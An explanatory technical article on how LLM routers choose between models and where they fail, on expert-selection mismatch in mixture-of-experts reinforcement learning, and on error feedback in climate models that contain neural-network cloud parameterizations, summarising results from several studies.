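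Products also switch models for reasons unrelated to the question, such as when the preferred model is unavailable and a fallback model answers instead. In the original GPT-5 design, a "mini" version of each model took over once a user had reached a usage limit. According to The Decoder, the later Instant model answered both when the router classified a question as not needing reasoning and when a user had run out of credits for heavier models, which happened especially often on the free plan. Someone who reaches the limit halfway through a difficult problem gets a weaker model for the rest of it, even though the router has worked correctly.

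OpenAI dropped one such fallback in September 2026, when it stopped moving Plus and Pro subscribers to a mini model after they reached the limit for voice conversations (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Where a fallback remains, engineers need to repeat their tests with it switched on, since a short test run may never reach the limit.

### How a router scores a request

Routers still have practical advantages. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the company Anyscale, pointed out to Goldman that engineers can upgrade one model at a time without retraining everything. (Routing inside a single network, as in mixture-of-experts models, is a different technique.)

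Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, use a simple scoring rule. For each candidate model, the router estimates p, the chance that the model will answer correctly, and c, the cost of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates

score = λ × p − (1 − λ) × c

and picks the model with the highest score. The number λ sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost. At 1 the router ignores cost, and at 0 it always picks the cheapest model. The router can't know the length of an answer in advance, so it bases the cost on the length of the request and the model's median answer length in the training data.

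Suppose λ is 0.9 and the router has two models to choose from.

| Request | Model | Chance of a correct answer | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.808 |
| Easy | Large | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.795 |
| Hard | Small | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.358 |
| Hard | Large | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.705 |

With these estimates, the easy request goes to the small model and the hard one to the large model. If the router wrongly rates the hard request as easy and gives the small model a 0.90 chance of answering correctly, the small model's score rises to 0.808 and it gets the request. The real chance of a correct answer then drops from 0.85 to 0.40. Sending the easy request to the large model wastes money but raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.95. Accuracy therefore falls most when the router rates hard requests as easy.

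A cascade offers some protection by trying a cheap model first and passing the request to a stronger one if the answer fails a quality check. Each failed first answer adds time and computation, and a fluent wrong answer may pass the check.

The hard part is estimating p. Many routers turn the request into a vector and check which models succeeded on similar past requests. But requests about the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty, and a model may have a weakness that the wording doesn't reveal. Varshney and colleagues instead run the request through an open model and read its internal activations at the last token, before it writes anything. A small network converts these activations into an estimate of p for every candidate model, including commercial models whose internals are not public. In one of their tests, the extra step added less than 1% to both cost and response time.

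### How much a router can gain

The natural comparison for a router is the best single model, used for everything. When the router also picks that model, the two systems give the same answer, so only diverted requests can make a difference. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, write this as an identity for harmful answers, and it holds equally for accuracy:

gain = share of requests diverted × average advantage on those requests.

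A router that diverts 20% of requests and improves accuracy on them by 5 points raises overall accuracy by 1 point. Out of 1,000 requests, for example, it might send 200 to other models, which turn 30 wrong answers into right ones and 20 right answers into wrong ones. Users would see 50 results change, but the net gain would be 10 correct answers, or 5% of the 200 diverted requests and 1% of all 1,000.

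How much a router can improve accuracy also depends on how often another model answers correctly when the most accurate one is wrong. Varshney and colleagues tested a pool of 11 large models. The most accurate model was right on 65.4% of questions, and at least one model was right on 89.3%. Their router was 10.9 points more accurate than the best model, a little under half the gain possible with a perfect router, and cost 74% less than always using the most expensive model.

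In a second pool of nine models, ranging from small ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all nine were right on more than half of the questions. The best model scored 82.2%, and a perfect router could have added only about 7 points. Varshney and colleagues' router added 1.2 points. Of the five other methods they tried, one added 1.1 points and the other four lost between 1.9 and 5.9. Those four saved money, but they diverted requests to models that did worse on average than the best model would have.

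None of these tests involved distribution shift, because the training and test questions were of the same kinds.

### A router that almost always chose the smallest model

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained three routers to choose between four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with about 2, 4, 26 and 31 billion parameters. They used 12,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset for training and another 3,000 for testing. A language model judged every model's answers, and the correct label for each instruction was the cheapest model that got full marks. Two routers used simple features of the instruction, such as length, punctuation and question words. The third was a small language model, fine-tuned for the task, that took the instruction's text as input.

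The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the instructions, and the three routers chose the correct label for 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40%. The routers had learned to pick the smallest model nearly every time, a failure called routing collapse. Garg and Sagtani count 621 errors in which a hard request went to the smallest model and one in which an easy request went to a larger model. These 622 errors are 20.7% of 3,000, so the count almost certainly refers to the Alpaca test.

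The cause is the lopsided labels, combined with training that treats every wrong label as equally bad. The 4-billion model was the correct label for 10.0% of the instructions, so before the router examines a request, the smallest model is 7.9 times as likely to be the correct label. To choose the 4-billion model instead, the router needs features that are at least 7.9 times as common among requests for that model as among requests for the smallest. For the largest model, with 4.2% of the labels, the ratio is 19. Length and punctuation are far less informative than that. Accuracy stayed at 79.30% when Garg and Sagtani replaced the features with random numbers, and also when they shuffled the labels.

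An engineer could miss the problem in a standalone test of the router, where a score of 79% might look respectable. Comparing that score with the score of a rule that always picks the most common label would reveal it. So would counting how many of the requests for each larger model the router finds, because two of the three routers found none.

Router accuracy then fell from 78.7% on familiar instructions to 39.2% on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The smallest model got full marks on 38.1% of these questions, or 39.3% if the 3% that no model solved are left out, which is almost exactly the router's score. The router therefore probably kept choosing the smallest model, which was now the right choice only half as often.

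Its mistakes had also become more serious. On the Alpaca instructions, the largest model got full marks only 6 percentage points more often than the smallest, so always choosing the smallest did fairly little harm. On the medical questions, the largest model picked the correct option 83.3% of the time and the smallest 42.9%. One question was about which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should receive. The smallest model answered "rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents, while the two largest models answered correctly.

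One possible remedy is to give the rarer labels more weight in training. A router trained this way picked the correct label only 41.6% of the time, but it used all four models. It correctly identified 47% of the requests for the smallest model, 13% and 9% for the two middle ones, and 55% for the largest. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable, but the evidence is weak because those four shares average 31%, and choosing at random would give 25%.

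They also suggest detecting medical and similar questions first and sending them to the 26-billion-parameter model by default, which seems more promising. That model scored 78.4% on the medical questions and typically took 2.8 seconds to answer, about the same as the much weaker 4-billion-parameter model.

Garg and Sagtani also blame the judge for the collapse. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the largest model chose the correct option for 82.1% of the questions, but the judge gave it full marks for only 58.3%, partly because a length limit cut off many answers. This distorts estimates of the benefit of routing, since the largest model's lead over the smallest was 28.9 points by correct options and only 15.9 by the judge's marks. The judge's low marks don't explain the collapse, because under the researchers' labelling rule, marking down the largest model makes a question count as unsolved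 and doesn't assign it to the smallest model, and because the routers had trained only on Alpaca.

### Mild and severe shifts

Collapse is an extreme case, and a better router may handle new subjects. Varshney and colleagues trained their router on science, technology and mathematics questions from the exam collection MMLU-Pro, then tested it on humanities and social science. In a harder test, they excluded *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, from the training data and tested the router only on HLE. The table shows the percentage of questions the chosen models answered correctly, which is a different measure from the label accuracy in Garg and Sagtani's study.

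| Router | Humanities, full training | Humanities, science training only | HLE, full training | HLE, none in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney and colleagues' router | 88.90 | 88.15 | 44.33 | 32.90 |
| GraphRouter | 91.29 | 85.61 | 49.96 | 32.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.78 | 85.36 | 29.80 | 23.43 |
| Separate predictor for each model | 86.93 | 86.53 | 39.02 | 12.82 |

Varshney and colleagues' router lost 0.74 points (before rounding) under the mild shift and 11.43 under the severe one. They call 0.74 the smallest loss of any router, but in their own results the last two rows of the table have slightly smaller losses. Both tests also removed part of the training data, so some of the loss may come from having fewer training questions.

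GraphRouter, which represents questions and models in a graph, scored best on both sets when the training data covered them, so an engineer who compared the routers only on familiar questions would have chosen it. When the training data did not cover the sets, it did worse on humanities questions than two of the other three routers in the table and no longer led on HLE.

The severe shift also made it much harder to estimate which questions a model could answer. A useful router should give a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. On HLE, without HLE training, Varshney and colleagues' router did so for about 64% of such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The other routers did so for 54% to 55%.

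### Similar requests that need different models

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) examined why routers fail on new kinds of task. They used two public collections of recorded model answers, RouterBench and SPROUT, which combine several families of questions such as school mathematics, programming and multiple-choice knowledge tests. They left out one family at a time, trained routers on the rest and tested them on the missing family. When they ignored cost, no router beat the single model that had performed best on the training families.

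Several routers did better when scoring included cost. The scores below are answer quality minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Nearest neighbours by internal activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
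| Varshney and colleagues' router, adapted | 0.6949 | 0.7829 |

A nearest-neighbour router finds the 100 training questions most similar to a new question and checks which models did well on them. When the training data includes questions from the same family as the new one, over 95% of the neighbours come from that family, so the router mostly has to recognise a familiar kind of test. When that family is missing, most of the neighbours come from one other family that is close in topic or wording, but its results are rarely the best predictor of which model to use.

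One reason is answer format. A multiple-choice question about physics and a request to derive a formula are close in meaning, but a model that is good at one may be poor or expensive at the other. When the search used vectors based on meaning, 76% of the neighbours on RouterBench and 59% on SPROUT had the same answer format as the new question. When it used internal activations from an open model, the figures were 99.9% and 90%. Restricting the meaning-based search to questions of the same format recovered about nine-tenths of the improvement on RouterBench but only about a quarter on SPROUT, so format explains only part of the improvement. The restriction also changed which families supplied the neighbours.

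On RouterBench, activations helped mostly by improving predictions of cost. Using them only to estimate cost raised the score from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while using them only to estimate quality raised it to 0.6754. On SPROUT, the quality estimates mattered more. Even so, better quality estimates did not let the router beat the best single model on quality alone.

The candidate models in both collections are old, such as GPT-3.5 in RouterBench. Each model also answered each question only once, so a weaker model that succeeded where the best one failed may have done so by luck, which no router can learn to predict. Torti and colleagues suggest collecting several answers per question.

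### Choosing the comparison model with hindsight

Torti and colleagues chose their best single model without using the test results. Some routing studies choose it from the test results themselves, which gives the single model an advantage that no company could have in practice. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much this matters, using data on 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. The score is the share of requests that led to a harmful answer, so lower is better.

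With the requests split at random, choosing the model with hindsight lowered the harm rate by only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on how many models were available. With whole categories held out, the advantage grew to between 4.5 and 11.3 points. A random split puts every category in the training data, so the safest model in training is usually almost as safe as the best one in the test. When a category is held out, the model that is safest on the other categories may do badly on the new requests, and only someone who already has the test results can know which model to choose instead.

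The choice of comparison reversed the verdict on the router. These are average harm rates with held-out categories:

| Models available | Single model chosen with hindsight | Single model chosen from training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

In each held-out category, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, so the model chosen with hindsight had a perfect score that the router could match but not beat. The router was on average 0.7 to 3.1 points better than a model that a company could have chosen without hindsight.

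In 82% to 91% of the tests behind that average, the router sent every held-out request to the model that Bhatti and Vaddina had picked from the training data, so the gain in those tests was zero.

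## Mixture-of-experts models: when tiny differences change the chosen expert

ChatGPT's router chooses between whole models, while a mixture-of-experts model makes a similar choice inside a single network. A small component called a gate picks which of several sub-networks, called experts, will process each piece of text. When two programs run the same model, rounding errors can cause the gate to pick different experts, even though engineers train the gate and experts together, which should make them fit each other well. Such differences can contribute to a collapse in training.

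### From a weighted blend to a few experts

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small networks together with a gating network that received the same input. The gate calculates a score xᵢ for each expert and converts the scores into weights:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ).

The weights are positive and add up to one. In earlier designs, training compared the experts' blended output with the right answer, so each expert learned to cancel the others' errors. Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert on its own complete answer. An expert that did better than average on a case got a larger weight for that case, and so more of the training on similar cases.

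The method was tested on four vowels, each described by two sound frequencies. The vowels formed two overlapping pairs, and different experts learned to distinguish the vowels within each pair. The system correctly classified 90% of the vowels from new speakers. An ordinary network was equally accurate but needed about twice as many passes through the training data.

Each expert is a local model with its own region of validity, and the 1991 gate moves gradually from one expert to another. Large language models use a cheaper version. They pass each token of text through a series of layers, many of which have their own gate and experts. Running every expert would take too much computation, so the gate keeps only the k experts with the highest scores. In the form that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, give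 for the Qwen3 models, the layer's output is

output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

Here Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output and sᵢ its score, and both sums run over the k chosen experts only.

### A jump at the edge between two experts

Suppose a layer has three experts and uses the best two. For one token, expert A's output is 1, B's is 3 and C's is −1. Two programs score the experts, and their scores for C differ by 0.002.

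| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Output with the best two | Output with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 2.000 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.54 | 1.0004 |
| Second program | 2.000 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.46 | 0.9996 |

With the 1991 gate, which uses all three experts, the output changes by less than 0.001, but with a gate that uses only the best two, C replaces B and the output falls by 1.08. This drop is B's weight (0.27) times the difference between B's and C's outputs (4). A model that uses only one expert per layer has no other expert to reduce the change.

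*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that these jumps occur where the lowest-scoring chosen expert ties with the highest-scoring rejected one. Such inputs take up no volume in the space of all inputs, so an exact tie is extremely unlikely. But a near tie can also change which expert is chosen if the gap between the scores is smaller than the error in calculating them.

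Designers can avoid the sudden change in output when a model switches experts. *ReMoE* (2024) uses every expert whose score is above zero and weights it by that score, so an expert's weight shrinks to zero before the expert drops out.

### One model in two programs

Near ties cause the most trouble in reinforcement learning, which many developers use to improve a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in good answers and lowers it for those in bad ones. To save time, developers use two programs that load the same weights: an inference engine to generate the answers and a training engine to calculate the weight updates.

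The boundary here is between the inference engine, which generates the answers, and the training engine, which receives them and recalculates each token's probability. The standard method assumes that both engines give the same probabilities, but in practice the probabilities differ slightly. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

The differences arise because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. Many developers use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and then adding 1 gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. The two engines often add in different orders because the inference engine generates one token at a time, while the training engine processes the whole answer at once.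 Both may also switch to different low-level code when the number of answers in a batch changes.

Tiny numerical differences usually stay small in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can change which experts are chosen, and that change affects every later layer. If each of 48 layers had an independent 5% chance of choosing different experts for a token, about 91% of tokens (1 − 0.95⁴⁸) would go to different experts in at least one layer.

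### How often the choices differ

Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems with one engine, then ran the same text through another. The engines chose different experts in about 10% of cases (counting each layer for each token separately), and 94% of tokens had a difference in at least one layer.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a smaller model with 24 layers, the engines chose different experts in 3.69 layers per token on average. They agreed in every layer for 8.0% of tokens, compared with the roughly 1.8% expected if differences were independent across layers. Some tokens therefore have many changed choices and others few, probably because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the gates above it.

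Choosing a different expert doesn't necessarily change the answer much, since the two experts may give similar outputs or have little weight. So Yu and colleagues also compared the scores that the engines gave to possible next tokens. They counted differences larger than 0.5, which is enough to change the relative odds of two tokens by a factor of about 1.6.

| Model and token position | Scores that differed by more than 0.5 |
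|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.003% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in every layer | 4.51% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in at least one layer | 10.35% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in seven or more layers | 18.48% |

Large differences were much more common in the mixture-of-experts model even when the engines chose the same experts for the current token. Different choices for earlier tokens may explain part of this, because the model also uses its results for those tokens. Yu and colleagues couldn't isolate this effect because only 0.25% of tokens followed a passage on which the engines had agreed completely. They conclude that changed choices greatly amplify the mismatch but are not its only source.

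### Ratios that multiply over an answer

For each token, engineers can calculate the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each ratio were instead randomly 1% above or below 1, the differences would mostly cancel, and the product would typically be between about 0.7 and 1.4.

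A single token can also dominate the product. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a few tokens, or even one, often triggered training collapse. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the engine that wrote the answer but only 0.01 in the training engine, a ratio of 1 to 40. The two engines' probabilities for the other tokens differed by about 0.001 on average, so an engineer who monitored only the average could easily miss the problem.

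### Replaying the recorded choices

A direct remedy is to record which experts the inference engine used and make the training engine use the same ones. Ma and colleagues call this Rollout Routing Replay. The training engine still calculates how much weight to give each expert from its own scores, so training can continue to adjust the gate.

Replay halved the measured mismatch for Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 measured for a dense model. It also made tokens with very different probabilities in the two engines about a tenth as common.

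They then compared training runs with and without replay. The table gives the best test score in each run and the step at which training collapsed, if it did. The ratio correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by its ratio, capped at 2.

| Model and task | No remedy | Ratio correction | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics | 62.23 (collapsed at step 60) | 66.24 (collapsed at step 105) | 71.83 |
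| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base version, mathematics | 61.69 (collapsed at step 105) | 69.22 | 70.73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, repairing software | 31.80 (collapsed at step 90) | – | 38.60 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.55 (collapsed at step 100) | – | 26.43 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed. Just after step 60 of the first uncorrected run, more than 10% of tokens had probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. In the mathematics runs, using both remedies gave slightly lower scores than replay alone.

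The scores probably exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because Ma and colleagues used the test problems to pick the best result from each run. The collapsed runs also had less time to improve. But the collapses are unlikely to be a coincidence, because the same pattern appeared in two model families and two kinds of task.

Other developers have had mixed results with replay. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important stability change specific to mixture-of-experts models. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch of Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, but rewards were the same with and without it. This kind of mismatch may therefore be harmless under some training settings, or take longer to cause harm.

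Replay slowed training by only about 3% in Ma and colleagues' test. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), the record of expert choices contains one 32-bit number for each chosen expert in each layer for nearly every token. For a 30,000-token answer from a model with 48 layers and eight chosen experts per layer, that is about 46 megabytes. The record also has to match the text exactly. *T1* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, had to add its own method to keep the record aligned with the text over many turns.

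*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that replay can itself introduce bias. Training often makes several updates from one batch of answers. After the first update, the gate might otherwise select different experts, but replay keeps using the recorded ones. The later updates then improve a combination of experts that the model might no longer select.

### Higher precision

Another remedy is to make the rounding errors smaller. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing BF16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format that is eight times as precise. In FP16, both orders of addition in the example above give about 1.0059. However, FP16 covers a much smaller range. Its largest value is about 66,000, and training software has to scale up very small numbers to stop them rounding to zero.

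Qi and colleagues say FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch, and they report better training for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Ratio corrections still fit the model to the training engine, although users receive answers from an inference engine. FP16 can reduce this problem too.

Smaller errors should change the choice of expert less often, but they can still change it. If eight times the precision reduced the chance of a different choice from 5% to 0.625% per layer, about 26% of tokens in the 48-layer example would still have a different choice in at least one layer.

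### Correcting the ratio

Engineers can also accept the mismatch and correct for it. If the training engine gives a token twice the probability that the inference engine did, the token is too rare in the sampled answers, so its contribution to the update should count double. This weighting makes the average correct for each token, given the text before it. But a few tokens with huge ratios between the two probabilities can dominate an update, so most methods limit the ratio or discard tokens whose ratios are extreme.

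Yu and colleagues found that the size of a ratio depends on how confident the model was. If p is the training engine's probability for a token, then

ratio = p + (1 − p) × exp(ε),

where ε is the difference between the engines in the logarithm of the token's odds. With ε at 1, the ratio is 1.86 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. The typical size of ε hardly depended on confidence, so a fixed limit on the ratio mainly affects uncertain tokens. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), uses a lower limit for tokens with a higher probability. Its default limits are 2.15 at p = 0.5 and 1.02 at p = 0.99.

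They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests and three training runs.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Full ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Ratio with a fixed limit | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
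| Discarding extreme tokens (IcePop) | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS scored highest for each model, but it led the next best method by less than one point, which is similar to the variation between runs. FP16 barely helped, in contrast to Qi and colleagues' results.

The uncorrected models also improved a little on average instead of collapsing, possibly because their answers were short. A sample from the trained Qwen1.5 model averaged about 130 tokens per answer, compared with roughly 10,000 in Ma and colleagues' measurements, so the ratios multiplied over far fewer tokens.

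A badly designed correction can do more damage than the mismatch. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed limit from 2 to 1.13, the Qwen1.5 model's average score fell to 8.88, far below what it was before training.

### Collapses without changed experts

Training can also collapse in dense models, which have no experts to switch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training engine because it uses the same code and always adds numbers in the same order. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM, a widely used inference engine.

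Training the dense model Qwen3-1.7B with VeXact kept the reward at around 0.93. In the usual set-up with vLLM, where the training engine recalculates the probabilities, the reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after about step 1,665. Standard measures of how far the model had moved looked almost normal during the first decline.

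With the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, and its score on competition mathematics fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534. This is strong evidence that numerical mismatch can cause a collapse, but it doesn't show how much of the collapse came from changes in which experts were chosen, because VeXact removes all numerical differences at once.

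The size of the updates also affects the mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained dense Qwen3 models and found that the mismatch grew during training, along with the noise in the updates. One model collapsed at around step 300. Most ratio corrections only postponed the collapse, and changing the number format did not prevent it. Making each update a tenth as large kept the mismatch low with the same engines and number format.

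Zhang and colleagues suggest that large, noisy updates push the model into a state where rounding errors have bigger effects. This is compatible with the VeXact results if mismatch and bad updates make each other worse.

They also noticed that the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 well before the collapse. Their upper limit on the error in an update rises with the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold. They used the growth in length as a warning sign and then halved the size of the updates at regular intervals, which stabilised training and raised the best test scores.

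### Unfamiliar inputs and specialisation

The name "expert" suggests that each sub-network handles a recognisable subject. In the 1991 vowel test by Jacobs and colleagues, the active experts did specialise, but only two or three were active in each run with four or eight experts. The rest had weights of practically zero.

Many experts in large language models work across languages. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) examined a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that had received further general training for Japanese. Of its 128 experts, 23 were specific to Japanese, 20 were specific to English, and 85 (66%) were shared. In a model with further training in Hebrew, 68% were shared. These figures concern only language, so the shared experts could still specialise in something else, such as grammar or numbers.

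The same study gives some evidence about less familiar inputs. Before the further training, the gates in the deep layers sent Hebrew and Japanese text mostly to a small number of experts, much as the routers trained on Alpaca instructions sent nearly every request to the smallest model. Further general training in Japanese largely corrected this. Fine-tuning on example answers alone brought almost no improvement in the deepest layers. Uneven use of experts leaves much of the model's capacity unused on such text, though it doesn't prove that the model's answers are worse.

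It is less clear whether unfamiliar inputs also produce more near ties. Ma and colleagues compared the engines' choices only on mathematics problems. Engineers could test this by recording the gap between the scores of the last chosen expert and the first rejected one, as Yu and colleagues did, and comparing the gaps for familiar and unfamiliar text.

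## Learned physics inside climate models

Some climate models now contain a neural network that estimates the effect of clouds. The network's output changes the simulated atmosphere, which then becomes the network's next input, so a small error can feed back on itself thousands of times. Researchers can rerun these simulations as often as their computers allow, and one experiment compared 2,970 of them.

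### The simulator and the network

A conventional climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, cuts each column into layers, and calculates how air, heat and water vapour move between them. The columns are usually more than 25 km wide. A thunderstorm fits inside one, so the model can't simulate it directly and estimates its effect with a set of hand-tuned formulas called a parameterization.

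A more accurate method runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every column, but is very slow. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of one model on the same 208 processor cores in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*. In a day of computing, the version with embedded cloud simulations simulated about half a year of climate, the version with a neural network 5.2 years, and the conventional version 26 years.

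The network learns to imitate the embedded cloud simulations. Researchers run the slow model, record the state of each column together with the heating and moistening that its clouds produced, and fit the network to these pairs. They then replace the cloud simulations with the network. At each step, typically 15 to 30 minutes of simulated time:

1. The simulator gives the network the temperature, humidity and other properties of each column.
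2. The network returns a rate of heating and a rate of moistening for each layer.
3. The simulator applies these rates, moves the air, and calculates the next state.

In a standalone test, which climate researchers call "offline", the network receives recorded states from runs in which the detailed cloud simulations supplied the heating and moistening. In a coupled, or "online", test, the network runs inside the simulator and receives states that its own earlier errors helped to produce. Some of these states may lie outside the range of its training data, so the network can cause its own distribution shift even if the simulated climate is the one it was trained on.

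### How a loop can amplify errors

Suppose the network adds an error of 0.01 at every step, and the loop multiplies the existing error by a number a. Then

e(t+1) = a × e(t) + 0.01,

where e(t) is the error after t steps and e(0) is zero. The table compares two values of a.

| Steps | Error with a = 0.98 | Error with a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 0.49 | 26 |
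| 500 | 0.50 | about 10,000 |

When a is 0.98, the error approaches 0.5 but never exceeds it, because at 0.5 the loop removes 0.01 per step, as much as the network adds. When a is 1.02, the error grows without limit. At 30 minutes per step, 500 steps cover about ten days.

The value of *a* depends on the network and the simulator together. If a column is slightly too moist and the network adds rain, the excess moisture shrinks. If the network adds heating instead, the air rises and draws in more moisture from below, so the excess grows.

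A standalone test can't distinguish the two loops because it supplies a correct state at every step, so it measures only the one-step error of 0.01. Reducing that error doesn't stabilize the unstable loop either. Halving it to 0.005 halves every number in the table, but with a at 1.02 the accumulated error still doubles about every 35 steps, so the improvement delays the failure by less than a day.

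A real atmosphere has thousands of interacting variables, and the effective value of *a* changes with the state of the atmosphere. A simulation would crash long before any error reached 10,000. Because weather is chaotic, even two runs of the same reference model differ from day to day, so researchers compare averages over months or years.

Yuval, O'Gorman and Hill (2020), in *Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization*, noted that neural networks coupled to climate models often cause instability or gradual climate drift. They built physical constraints into the network's structure, and their simulations of an idealised domain ran stably with several network designs and grid sizes.

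### An experiment with 2,970 networks

In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a network's standalone error predicts its coupled error. They used a simplified, ocean-covered planet with fixed sea temperatures and permanent southern summer. They compared nine versions of the network's inputs and training method, and trained 330 networks for each, with randomly chosen sizes, learning rates and other settings. They then ran each of the 2,970 networks inside the simulator for up to one simulated year.

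The standard version received relative humidity and "memory", the researchers' term for the heating and moistening rates from the previous step. The table shows this version and five of the eight variations. The coupled errors cover only the runs that lasted the full year. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks ranked in the same order in both tests and 0 if the orders were unrelated.

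| Version | Standalone heating error (K per day) | Runs that lasted a year | Median coupled temperature error (K) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 | 0.86 |
| No memory | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.28 | 0.31 |
| Specific instead of relative humidity | 1.96 | 16.6% | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.24 | 0.86 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.51 | 0.35 |
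| Trained on absolute instead of squared error | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.64 | 0.71 |

Fewer than half of the standard version's runs finished without crashing. Among those, networks with lower standalone error usually had lower coupled error. The relationship was much weaker in versions without memory or without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

Much of the variation in both kinds of error came from the amount of dropout, so the 0.86 correlation is probably due in part to heavy dropout making a network worse in both tests. When no network used dropout, the correlation for temperature fell to 0.35, and the one for moisture disappeared.

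The last two rows of the table show why neither standalone error nor survival is enough on its own. Both changes reduced standalone error. Removing dropout also reduced coupled error but caused more crashes, while training on absolute error prevented many crashes but made the surviving runs less accurate.

Lin and colleagues do not settle what causes this difference. It may arise because minimising absolute error favours predicting the median outcome, while minimising squared error favours the mean. If three columns with the same recorded state warm by 0, 0 and 9 degrees, the median is 0 and the mean is 3. A network that always predicts 0 is right in two cases out of three, but over many steps it misses all of the warming.

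### Memory, humidity and several climates

Memory probably helps because the embedded cloud simulations carry information from one step to the next. Two columns can have the same average temperature and humidity even though only one contains a developing storm, and the previous step's heating helps the network distinguish them. However, once the network is coupled to the climate model, this input comes from the network's own earlier predictions, so memory adds a second path by which errors can feed back into the network.

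Specific humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air, while relative humidity compares that amount with the most the air can hold at its temperature. Warmer air can hold more vapour, so a small temperature error can give the network specific humidities it has never received. Relative humidity mostly stays between 0 and 100%. Using it instead of specific humidity raised survival from 16.6% to 42.7%, but the difference in coupled error was too small to be statistically reliable.

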